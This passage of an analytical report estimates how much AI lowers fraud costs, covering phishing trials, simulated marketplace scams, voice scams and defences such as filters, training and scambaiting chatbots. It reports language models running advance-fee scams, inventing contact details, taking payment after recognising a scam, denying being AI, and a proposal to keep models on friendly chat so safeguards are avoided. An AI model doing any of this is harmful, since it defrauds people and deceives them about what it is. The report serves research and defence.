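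### Are newer models more persuasive?

These trials can show AI's progress only by comparing it with human writers in the same trial, and even then the human baselines differ between trials. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding and Park, 2024) compared GPT-4's emails with ones that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting readers' mental shortcuts. Among 112 recruited participants, 30% to 44% clicked on the GPT-4 emails and 69% to 79% on the V-Triad ones. Heiding's next trial, which used 2024 models, showed no gap between emails written by AI and by human experts.

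The researchers also graded the software's work themselves. They would have left 71% of the 2024 emails unchanged, up from 25% in their 2023 study. This suggests the software improved, though the graders knew which emails they were judging and the 2023 figure probably rests on few emails.

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported a similar reversal, with its AI system doing 31% worse than its human testers in 2023 and 24% better by March 2025. The company designed both sides of the comparison and benefits from concern about AI phishing. Relative figures can also make a small change look large. A 24% improvement would raise a 4% click rate only to about 5%.

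In one of two trials that used models from 2025, Reuters and Heiding sent nine emails written by five chatbots to 108 older American volunteers, and about 11% clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025). Five of the nine emails drew clicks. Meta AI wrote two of these, xAI's Grok two and Claude one. The trial shows that consumer chatbots will produce emails that work on some older people, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether the chatbots' emails work better than ordinary scams.

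In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to tailor phishing emails to students, starting with only their email addresses. Eight of 28 students clicked on a tailored email, and one of 28 clicked on a generic one. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups differed. The tailored emails went to volunteers from cybersecurity and machine-learning courses, while the generic ones went to engineering students from a university list about three weeks later.

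Maroni's software often had trouble identifying its target. In a separate test, it picked the right name from several candidates only about half the time. Of the three students who replied to their tailored emails, one pointed out a wrong name and another a wrong interest. Heiding's software avoided much of this problem because his volunteers had supplied their university and field.

| Trial | Recipients | Source of the AI emails | AI | Skilled human | Generic |
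|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and Park | 112 volunteers | GPT-4 (2023) | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 university staff | GPT-4 (2023) | 12.2% | 10.9% | – |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university staff | Small open models (2024–25) | 10.0% | 24.2% | 4.1% |
| Carrier Management | 108 older volunteers | Five chatbots (2025) | 11% | – | – |
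| Maroni | 56 students | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 29% | – | 4% |

None of these trials used a model from 2026. Today's models probably write better emails and make fewer mistakes about the target, but this table can't show by how much. The results for human-written emails set a rough ceiling for text alone, which varies by recipient group. In Braunschweig, matching a skilled writer would have raised the click rate from 10% to 24%. A model could in principle do better, for example by doing half an hour's worth of research on every target.

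### From a click to a loss

A click alone earns the fraudster nothing. The visitor still has to type in a password or card number, the stolen details have to work, and the fraudster has to cash out. The trials track people only as far as the click or the data entry.

The share of people who continue from one step of a phishing attack to the next varies widely. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of those who clicked entered data. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, the click rate was 12.5%, but only 3% of recipients submitted a password in the campaigns that asked for one. Bethany and colleagues also cite a pre-LLM study of real phishing sites, in which at least 7.4% of visitors gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. That is close to the highest of the three conversion rates that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from marketing. If the 7.4% rate applied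 to the tailored AI emails in Braunschweig, about 0.7% of recipients would become victims.

By Herley's reasoning about absurd emails, a more convincing email might attract worse prospects, raising *r*, the probability of a response, but lowering *p*, the probability that a person who responds pays. The data from Bethany and colleagues do not show such a drop at the step they could measure. The pretext with the most clicks also had the largest share of clickers who entered data. With the eclipse email, GPT-4 drew about 50% more clicks than the human writer, and about 40% of its clickers entered data, compared with 38% of the human's. Payment is a much bigger commitment than filling in a form, however, so the drop could still come later.

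Some clicks do not show that the recipient believed the email. Security software opens links to inspect them, and Maroni excluded four such visits, three of them to links in tailored emails. Recipients may also click out of curiosity on an email they already suspect. In Braunschweig, 19 of the 498 people who clicked filled in a questionnaire about why, too few to show how common such clicks are.

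Other studies are even further from measuring losses. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) gave people messages with increasing amounts of workplace information and asked them what they would do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* had people rate AI-written emails and real phishing emails for suspicion, because testing such emails on their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns. These studies can show which details make a message believable, but people who know they are judging emails pay more attention than people clearing an inbox.

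The defender can also limit what happens after the click. Czybik and colleagues regard technical controls as the most reliable protection, because some staff will always click. If a service requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, a fraudster can't open the account with a stolen password alone. Limiting what each account can reach reduces the damage when a fraudster gets in. These controls lower *p* and *K*, the amount the fraudster keeps, whether a person or an LLM wrote the email.

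Clicks can also be expensive for defenders when no money is stolen. Bethany and colleagues describe an attack on the university they studied in which fraudsters hijacked seven accounts and tried to divert payments abroad. Dealing with it took more than 2,000 staff hours, costing $73,500, or about $10,500 per account. The university estimates that the time staff spent on phishing over two years cost $4.8 million. An AI tool that raises the click rate adds to these costs even if the fraudsters earn nothing from the extra clicks.

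## Tests of AI running the scam conversation

The phishing trials ended with a click or a completed form. In many other frauds, the fraudster has to talk the victim into paying. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a fee for something that never arrives, usually after asking a few questions. Romance scams and many investment scams take much longer conversations, and a worker has to answer each reply.

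### What scam workers cost

According to the UN human rights office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations, and about three quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region of South-East Asia. Recruiters deceived most of the workers about the job or its conditions. The number of workers is uncertain because the operations are hidden. A 2023 UN estimate reported by UNOG Newsroom was at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia.

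OHCHR also cites an estimate that the Mekong scam industry is worth $43.8 billion a year, or about $146,000 for each of 300,000 workers. Operators set a similar target in a contract they forced on one Bangladeshi man, which required him to make $200,000 in profit over 18 months, or about $133,000 a year.

The workers cost very little. Survivors described working more than 16 hours a day, and none of those OHCHR interviewed received the full salary recruiters had promised. Some had to pay a "bill" for recruitment and living costs before they could leave. Operators charged one person over $3,000 and asked another for $4,500. Those bills come to roughly $170 to $250 a month over an 18-month contract. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of a worker, because operators had reason to inflate the bills and the bills may not cover guards, buildings and bribes.

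Operators can also make money from the workers by selling them to other compounds or demanding ransoms, in one case $30,000. Yisroel Mirsky, who worked on the romance-baiting study with Gressel, suggests that because of this income, syndicates may not yet feel forced to automate (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*).

### A simulated marketplace scam

In November 2026, Squire tested whether widely available models would carry on the conversation in a small advance-fee scam. The seller on a buy-and-sell site offers patio furniture for free, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire instructed ten models to play the seller, without using the word "scam" or any trick to get around their safeguards. The same model also played the buyer. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, for a total of 1,200 across the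 ten models.

Buyers paid in 737 conversations (61%), typically by the third turn. Running both sides of all the conversations cost about $18, or 2.5 cents per payment.

| Buyer | What persuades the buyer to pay | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to send the money to | 89% |
| Progressive | Also a delivery time and stable terms | 87% |
| Cautious | Also something that lowers the risk, such as paying half on delivery | 92% |
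| Guarded | A sign that the seller can be found again, such as a phone number | 21% |

These percentages leave out conversations in which the seller refused the task or stopped selling to warn the buyer. The cautious buyers almost always paid after the seller offered to take $35 now and $35 on delivery. Squire counts this as a successful scam, since the seller keeps $35 and delivers nothing.

The models behaved very differently as sellers. The next table shows how each one's 120 conversations ended, apart from five that settled nothing.

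| Seller | Refused or warned | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Cost per advance payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 0.1 cents |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 0.4 cents |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 cents |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | 5.4 cents |
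| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 | 0.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 3.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 13.3 cents |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Grok refused every time. Muse often stepped out of its role to give the buyer safety advice. Opus usually kept talking but let the buyer pay on delivery, which turned the scam into an ordinary sale. GPT took money from all three easier buyers and agreed to payment on delivery only when the guarded buyer pressed for it. Counting refusals would therefore make GPT and Opus look similar, although GPT took money more than three times as often.

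Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM took money from the guarded buyer in 19, 15 and 12 of 30 conversations each, often by inventing a name or phone number. Kimi gave a phone number in 16 of these conversations and received a payment in all 16. A real buyer could have called the number, but the simulated buyers could not because Squire confined both sides to the chat.

In 472 conversations, the seller identified the deal as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. In 133 of these, it took the money anyway, sometimes after reasoning that its own intentions were honest. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet's reasoning included "I do intend to deliver".

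The payment rates do not predict how often people would pay. Squire wrote the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. Because one model played both sides, a high rate may reflect a gullible buyer as much as a skilled seller. Some models also suspected they were being tested, which may have made them behave better. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) also studied scams between models, with no human victims.

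The cost figures are more useful, because the scam could be profitable at a far lower payment rate. A conversation cost about 1.5 cents, so payments of $35 would cover the cost of the conversations if one buyer in 2,300 paid. A person who earns $2.25 an hour (the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues used) and spends five minutes on each chat costs 19 cents per chat, and would need about one buyer in 190 to pay.

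Squire did not test creating accounts, posting listings or moving the money. Romance-baiting operators paid at least $70 for identity documents. If each account needed documents at that price and the marketplace closed the account after 100 conversations, it would cost 70 cents per conversation, nearly 50 times as much as the AI chat. About one buyer in 50 would then have to pay for the scam to break even.

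### A week of texting with volunteers

Gressel and colleagues tested AI on people who did not know they were talking to it. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One stranger was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

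Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished. The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, compared with 18% for the human. Volunteers rated their trust in the AI at 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the human.

The result for the app is uncertain because the percentages represent only about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. If those four also installed the AI's app, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If they were four different people, it would arise about 18% of the time. The two requests also differed, so that volunteers would not become suspicious at hearing the same one twice. The human suggested a game, while the AI asked volunteers to try an app it claimed to have written, so some may have installed it as a favour to a friend.

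The difference in trust is better supported, as a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. They described it as a good listener, and one called the conversation "almost addictive". The AI may have done better partly because it gave volunteers more attention than an employee who was texting during a working day. Scam operations pay for many hours of attention, so this advantage would matter to them too. However, the employees lacked the long experience of real scammers, who might have done better.

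Only one volunteer realized without being told that one of the strangers was a chatbot, according to Greenberg. Once the researchers revealed this, 20 of the 22 could tell which one it was.

Many real targets stop replying after the first few messages. The trial could not measure this because its volunteers had agreed to chat every day. It also lasted one week instead of several months, and it asked volunteers to install an app, which costs nothing, rather than send money. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI can build trust, but it does not measure *p*, the share of people who respond and go on to pay.

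The companies that provide the models could make this use harder. In Gressel's 2025 tests, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were told to pass as human denied being AI every time someone asked. Greenberg reports that the researchers repeated the test with newer models in 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted being AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the other person insisted that deceiving people was unethical, but Claude never did when simply asked whether it was a bot.

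Anthropic told Greenberg that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, rather than the friendly chat alone. A safety filter has little to detect in friendly chat. In Gressel's tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of simulated tax scams but only 2% of simulated romance-baiting chats, and those flags were for harmless messages.

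Squire's prices suggest that trafficked workers may no longer be cheaper than AI, although insiders told Gressel's team that they were. If a romance scam takes 40 exchanges a day for 30 days, a worker running 20 scams at once handles 24,000 exchanges a month. If Squire's conversations averaged three exchanges, 24,000 exchanges would cost about $32 with GLM-5.3 and $224 with Claude Opus 5.5. The real cost would be higher, because the model would have to reread a longer conversation at each exchange. Even at five times the price, GLM would cost $160 a month, slightly less than the $170 to $250 estimated above for a worker.

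### Phone calls

Phone scams need more labour than text scams because a caller can talk to only one person at a time. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could carry out the steps of five phone scams. The agent ran each scam five times on real websites, with a researcher playing a victim who believed everything. It succeeded in 36% of calls. Some failures came from mishearing a username or password.

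A successful call cost 12 to 28 cents for four of the scams and $2.51 for a bank transfer. Most of the bank transfer's cost came from processing the bank's long web pages. These figures leave out failed calls. The bank transfer worked once in five attempts, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success cost about $12.55.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) recruited 240 people online to play an employee of an invented company and take a phone call from an AI that tried to obtain confidential information. The information was disclosed by 77% of people who had received no warning and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on the warning, which implies a little under 40 cents per call.

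About two thirds of the participants found the call realistic. But they were protecting invented information, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own bank details. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) also criticises these early studies for not examining how people judge whether a voice is genuine.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer-service calls in September. Three leading agents cost 19 to 21 cents per call, about half the cost of the 2024 calls, although the calls may have differed in length. The best agent, Grok Voice, completed 45% of its calls and the weakest completed 17%. The success rate was 56% when the customer made two requests and 24% when they made four, although the tasks also differed. None of the calls were scams, so the results are better evidence of what an AI call costs than of how likely it is to deceive someone.

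AI saves fraudsters less money on phone calls than on text. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the four cheaper scams cost roughly $3.50 to $9 per hour of calls, more than the $2.25 global average wage. Even at half that cost, $1.75 to $4.50, AI would not clearly be cheaper than the lowest-paid callers. AI saves much more when the scam needs a fluent speaker of a rich country's language, and it also lets a fraudster make hundreds of calls at once without recruiting anyone.

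### BCG's forecast of a 90% fall in costs

Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?*, estimate that AI could cut the cost of running scams by 90% or more and at least double the number of successful ones. They work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises banks. The article gives no breakdown of the costs behind the estimate, but it does set out several assumptions:

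- AI agents run the whole scam without human help, from finding victims and creating accounts to learning which payments get past a bank's checks.
- The abilities of AI agents keep growing tenfold a year, as BCG says they have since 2024, so that within one to two years a model can run a scam lasting days or weeks.
- Open models, which anyone can download, catch up with the leading ones within six to 12 months, and criminals can get versions without safeguards within days of release.

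The tests support a saving of this size for text conversations. In the marketplace example, AI cuts the cost of a chat by 92%, from 19 cents to 1.5 cents. But if the account costs another 70 cents per conversation, the total falls by only a fifth, from 89 cents to about 72 cents.

A romance-baiting operation could save more. In Gressel's Myanmar division, 87% of staff handle conversations. Even if conversation made up the same share of costs, a 90% saving would also require cutting spending on senior staff, accounts or money laundering.

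If costs fell by BCG's figure of 90%, the same budget would pay for ten times as many scams, yet BCG forecasts a rise of "twofold—or more". If the rise is close to twofold, something besides the cost of conversation must limit fraud, such as the supply of victims or the defences of banks.

Gressel's agent kept a scam conversation going for a week in early 2025. BCG was therefore too cautious, as far as the conversation alone is concerned, when it wrote in June 2026 that models could not yet run scams lasting several days. There is much less evidence that AI can handle the payment step. Fang's agent completed a single bank transfer, with a victim who handed over every password it asked for.

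### The labour that AI could replace

The tests suggest that AI can replace most of the workers who find targets and befriend them by text. These workers make up about 260 of the 300 people in the Myanmar division. AI can also handle the request for money when the amount is a small delivery fee. None of the tests shows that AI can do the jobs of the other 40 or so people, who manage the operation, persuade victims to make large payments, launder the money and run the technology.

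Mirsky expects a human to take over at the end of an automated romance scam. This would also avoid the AI providers' safeguards, because the model would handle only friendly conversation.

Replacing chat workers with AI would save operators the cost of the workers' upkeep and remove the need for large compounds, which are expensive to guard and easy for police to find. Raids have already pushed some operations into villas and other small sites, according to a UN analyst quoted by B360 Nepal. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that scammers with AI could work from a two-bedroom apartment.

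Automation could also make the senior staff the new bottleneck. If AI brought eight times as many victims to the point of paying, the 40 or so people left in the Myanmar division could not handle them all. The syndicate would have to recruit more people skilled at extracting large payments, or use AI for work that insiders say is too important to automate.

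## Trials of detection, training and scambaiting

AI favours fraudsters only if it saves them more than it saves defenders. Researchers have tested three defences: filters that detect phishing emails, training that teaches staff to recognise them, and chatbots that pose as victims.

### What AI writing hides from a filter

A filter can judge an email by its wording, its links, its sender and the sender's behaviour, such as whether they have written to this person before or are contacting hundreds of companies at once. AI writing mainly weakens the evidence from wording, because a fraudster with an LLM still needs a domain to send from and a page to link to.

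LLMs remove the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give phishing away. They also reduce subtler differences between phishing and legitimate mail. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, scored emails for persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on all 21 combinations of techniques the review compared. In AI-written mail, phishing scored higher on only two, because LLMs make legitimate messages more persuasive too.

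Chen and colleagues also ran ten existing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, on human-written and AI-written text. The score they used is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on AI-written text, and the best, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The human and AI emails came from different collections, which may explain part of the gap.

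In a better-controlled comparison, LLMs reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in several ways. The detector SecureNet scored 0.74 when the LLM mostly swapped in synonyms and 0.46 when it rewrote more freely. Another detector, ScamLLM, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. The messages that detectors missed contained fewer urgent demands and requests to log in or submit information. This somewhat limits how far fraudsters can disguise their messages, since they eventually have to ask for something, though they can leave the request for a later message.

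These detectors saw only text, while a deployed filter also checks senders and links. Those extra checks helped little in the Braunschweig trial, where the university's defences flagged one tailored email out of 3,949.

### LLMs as detectors

An LLM can also judge what the sender of an email wants. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues gave four chatbots 20 emails, four of each of five kinds, including legitimate emails and phishing emails written by GPT-4. Claude, the best of the chatbots, recognised one of the four GPT-4 phishing emails when asked only about each email's intent, and all four when asked how likely each email was to be suspicious.

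The second question presumably made Claude warier of every email, including legitimate ones. Four legitimate emails are far too few to measure that effect. Even if Claude had cleared all four, its true false-positive rate could have been as high as about 50%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need Claude to clear about 3,000 legitimate emails without a mistake.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, did better. It scored well above 90% at detecting phishing, with few false positives, and caught several harmless-looking emails that had fooled people, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the trial with 101 volunteers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the trial's AI emails.

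AI companies have another chance to detect phishing because they can see the request before the model writes the email. Chen and colleagues describe a method that adds a hidden tag to the output when a prompt looks like a phishing request, so the company can block the text. Only three of the 18 defences they reviewed work at this stage. None of the three can stop a fraudster who runs an open model on a private computer.

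### Why false positives dominate the cost of filtering

Suppose an email provider handles a million emails, 1,000 of them phishing. A filter that catches 99% of phishing and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail would block 990 phishing emails and 999 legitimate ones. The table compares a tenfold increase in the false-positive rate with a tenfold increase in phishing.

| | 1,000 phishing emails, 0.1% false positives | 1,000 phishing emails, 1% false positives | 10,000 phishing emails, 0.1% false positives |
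|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing caught | 990 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Phishing missed | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 999 | 9,990 | 990 |
| Share of blocked mail that is phishing | 50% | 9% | 91% |

When a filter blocks mail automatically, most of the defender's cost comes from losing legitimate mail. If the filter's error rate rises tenfold, so does that cost, but it hardly changes with the number of attacks. More phishing emails get through as attacks increase. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, about 5% of recipients clicked and entered data, so 100 missed emails might lead to five stolen passwords. Extra attacks also raise the defender's costs if staff check each blocked email by hand.

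AI-written phishing is therefore a greater burden on defenders when it resembles ordinary mail than when there is more of it. If the two kinds of mail become harder to tell apart, defenders must either miss more phishing or block more legitimate mail. In Chen and colleagues' results, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that a DeepSeek model had written, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. Yet both scored 0.20 overall, which means that XGBoost also flagged far more legitimate mail.

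High accuracy in a test can hide this problem. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that was 94.26% accurate on 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails. Its F1-score, which reflects both missed phishing and false alarms, was 84.39%. If that score refers to the phishing emails, the two figures imply that the detector caught about 93% of phishing and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of legitimate mail. At those rates, it would catch about 930 phishing emails in the earlier example of a million emails, but block about 55,000 legitimate ones.

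The dates of the test emails may also have made the task easier. The legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002, and the phishing emails from 2015 to 2024, so the detector could have used differences between the two periods to tell them apart.

Using an LLM as a filter adds a cost for every email it reads. If 1,000 of a million emails are phishing, the fraudster pays to write 1,000, but the defender pays to scan all million. If reading and writing an email each cost $0.002, the low end of the price range for generating a tailored email, the fraudster spends $2 and the defender $2,000. The defender can spend less by running cheap checks first and sending only doubtful messages to the LLM. Blocking identical copies of a phishing email without having the LLM read them also saves money, unless the fraudster has each copy reworded.

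### Training staff to spot phishing

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a 2023 trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months. One group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four saw lessons that were either general or about the email they had just received, and either plain text or interactive.

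On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email mattered far more.

| Fake email | Click rate, untrained | Click rate, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
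| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |

The untrained group's click rate averaged about 14% across the trial's ten emails, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. In Braunschweig, tailoring emails with AI multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. A fraudster could therefore gain far more from AI tailoring than an organisation gains from training its staff this way.

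Few people learned much from the lessons. In a typical month only about 10% of employees clicked, so the rest saw no lesson. More than half of those who saw one left the page within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter completed it. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed more of the plain-text lessons were more likely to click later.

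Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Someone who ignores one phishing email may still click on a later one, so a fraudster who keeps emailing the same organisation will eventually get a click.

Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had just completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. If the course takes half an hour and staff time costs $30 an hour, training a workforce of this size costs about $297,000 a year.

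Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, tested training on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. One group watched 15 short videos and took a quiz, a second also practised on sample emails, and a control group had no training until after the trial. Each person then received one fake phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% for trained staff and 9.8% for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

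This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. The company wanted most of its staff trained, so the control group had only 462 people. With so few, the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about two points to an increase of three and a half. The 1.7-point benefit at the hospital falls within that range.

Rozema and Davis also rated the fake emails for difficulty on a scale from the US standards agency NIST, which considers how many warning signs an email contains and how closely it resembles the messages staff normally receive. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. Trained staff clicked on hard emails about five percentage points less often than the control group, but on easy ones about four points more often. The benefit for hard emails may not carry over to other phishing, because the same company supplied both the training and the fake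 emails.

Earlier laboratory studies found clearer benefits, but they mostly tested students on quizzes soon after a lesson. Ho and colleagues cite research in which such gains had disappeared after four or five months. They also cite a workplace trial in which an email warning of consequences for failing future tests worked as well as training. This suggests much of the benefit of training comes from reminding people that phishing exists, which costs almost nothing.

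Rozema and Davis recommend spending more on technical protection, such as passkeys and hardware security keys. These replace the password, so an employee who clicks a phishing link has nothing useful to type into the fake login page.

### What scammers told chatbots

Scambaiting chatbots try to identify the bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets that scammers use to collect money. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed 154 days of activity by a system that used ChatGPT to play ten victims. The system wrote to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used.

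Scammers replied in 1,285 cases, just under half. About half of the addresses that did not reply were already inactive. In 466 cases (17.7% of all cases), the scammer revealed details of a mule account. This took 10 messages and 7.4 days on average, though half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days.

A person checked every message for safety before it was sent. During the first 120 days, the operators sent ChatGPT's text unchanged, and 17.8% of conversations led to a disclosure. In the remaining 34 days they could edit it, and the rate was similar, at 17.3%, but disclosures came sooner.

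The system sent 9,477 messages, or about 20 per disclosure. If checking each message takes a minute and staff time costs $30 an hour, each disclosure costs about $10 in staff time. Without the checks, the only cost would be the AI, probably a few cents per disclosure.

The operators passed the details to law enforcement and to FS-ISAC, a network through which financial firms share information about threats. Siadati and colleagues measured how often and how fast scammers disclosed accounts and how well the conversations went, but not what the banks did next. The value of a $10 disclosure depends on whether a bank freezes the account before another victim pays into it. In the pharmacy spam trade, complaints about individual accounts did get them closed, but most pharmacies found another bank.

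*The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which a chatbot posed as a customer and contacted 53 sellers of illicit video chats on the messaging app Telegram. Thirty of them revealed at least one way to pay. These conversations had a median length of three rounds. The success rate was higher than in the email trial partly because a seller has to tell any customer how to pay. The most common payment method was USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. About 42% of the payment details arrived as images, so the system needed software that could read text in pictures.

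### When the scammer is also a machine

An AI agent can hold a conversation for a cent or two, so a scambaiter who keeps it talking costs the fraudster little and has to target the mule accounts instead.

Satyam and colleagues, whose simulation made scamming unprofitable once scambaiters were 55% to 60% of the people scammers talked to, also examined how many accounts scambaiters would expose. After each message, the simulated scammer uses Bayes' rule to update *p*, the estimated chance that the other party is a real victim:

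new *p* = *v* × *p* / (*v* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*))

Here *v* is the probability that a real victim would have sent such a message and *b* the probability that a scambaiter would have. If *p* is 70% and a scambaiter is twice as likely as a real victim to send the message, *p* falls to about 54%. A scammer who becomes too doubtful leaves before revealing an account.

Scambaiters expose the most accounts when they make up about 45% of contacts. At that share, 1,000 conversations expose about 81 accounts, compared with 39 when scambaiters are 10% of contacts. Above 45%, scammers become so suspicious that they abandon many conversations early. Making scamming unprofitable takes a larger share of scambaiters, so defenders with that goal would deploy more of them than defenders who want to collect accounts.

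Asking directly for account details works only on scammers who don't realise they are talking to a scambaiter. In the simulation, pushy scambaiters got account details in 22.9% of conversations and patient ones in 9.9%. When the scammer became modestly better at spotting scambaiters, both got them in just under 10%. The real system that Siadati and colleagues studied would be vulnerable to detection because its messages repeated phrases such as "let me know where to send the money", which a scammer's software could learn to recognise.

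Satyam and colleagues conclude that if both sides improve at the same pace, the defender gains. Their simulation supports this less well than they suggest. They rate the scammer's skill at detecting scambaiters and the scambaiter's skill at imitating victims from 0 to 1. On the path they call equal, the scambaiter is ahead at every step after the start and ends at 0.75, while the scammer ends at 0.5. The two scales also measure different things, so equal numbers need not mean equal effort or cost. When the scammer's skill is 1 and the scambaiter's is 0.5, the share of conversations that expose an account falls from 22.9% to 8.7%.

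The simulation also shows which kind of automation would help scammers most. A campaign ends when scambaiters have exposed all 50 of its mule accounts. The table shows the effect of three eightfold changes. The total is the number of conversations multiplied by the scammer's average points per conversation.

| Eightfold change | Conversations before the accounts run out | Points per conversation | Total points |
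|---|---|---|---|
| More conversations per day | 681 → 672 | 23.8 → 23.7 | 16,200 → 15,900 |
| Cheaper conversations | 758 → 543 | 29.3 → 40.1 | 22,200 → 21,800 |
| More targets, same number of scambaiters | 1,077 → 3,934 | 27.3 → 51.8 | 29,400 → 203,800 |

The three starting points describe the same campaign and seem to differ by chance, so small changes mean little. Cheaper conversations earn the scammer more each time, but they also keep the scammer talking to scambaiters for longer, which exposes the mule accounts sooner. As a result, the scammer's total earnings hardly change. Reaching more people, which an AI agent makes easy, is much more profitable because scambaiters then make up a smaller share of the people the scammer talks to.

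These totals hold only if the scammer never gets new mule accounts. Real gangs can recruit more mules, though this takes time and money. A scammer who takes cryptocurrency can create a new wallet address for every conversation at almost no cost, so exposing one address does the scammer little harm unless investigators can link it to the others.

### Sharing what defenders learn

A scammer's software can test different messages until one gets through, but a large email provider, phone company or bank sees many attempts from the same campaign and can share what it learns with others. Information about a campaign's domains, accounts and money mules stays useful longest, because these are harder to replace than wording.

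Staff can contribute to this even if training does not stop them clicking. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 9.6% of recipients reported the fake email to the security team. At that rate, a phishing email sent to 1,000 employees would produce nearly 100 reports, and the team may need only the first few to remove it from everyone's inbox. An email tailored to one person will get one report at most, but that report can still help the other targets if it identifies a domain that the fraudster used for all of them.

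Scambaiting needs cooperation even more. According to Satyam and colleagues, a single organisation can use scambaiters to collect useful information, but many organisations must deploy them together to make scamming unprofitable. In their simulation, the scammer breaks even when scambaiters make up about 58% of those who reply, or 1.4 for every real person. If a campaign sends 330,000 texts and 1% of recipients reply, that means about 4,600 chatbots on the scammer's list of numbers. A phone company could supply them more easily than a bank, because it controls unused numbers.

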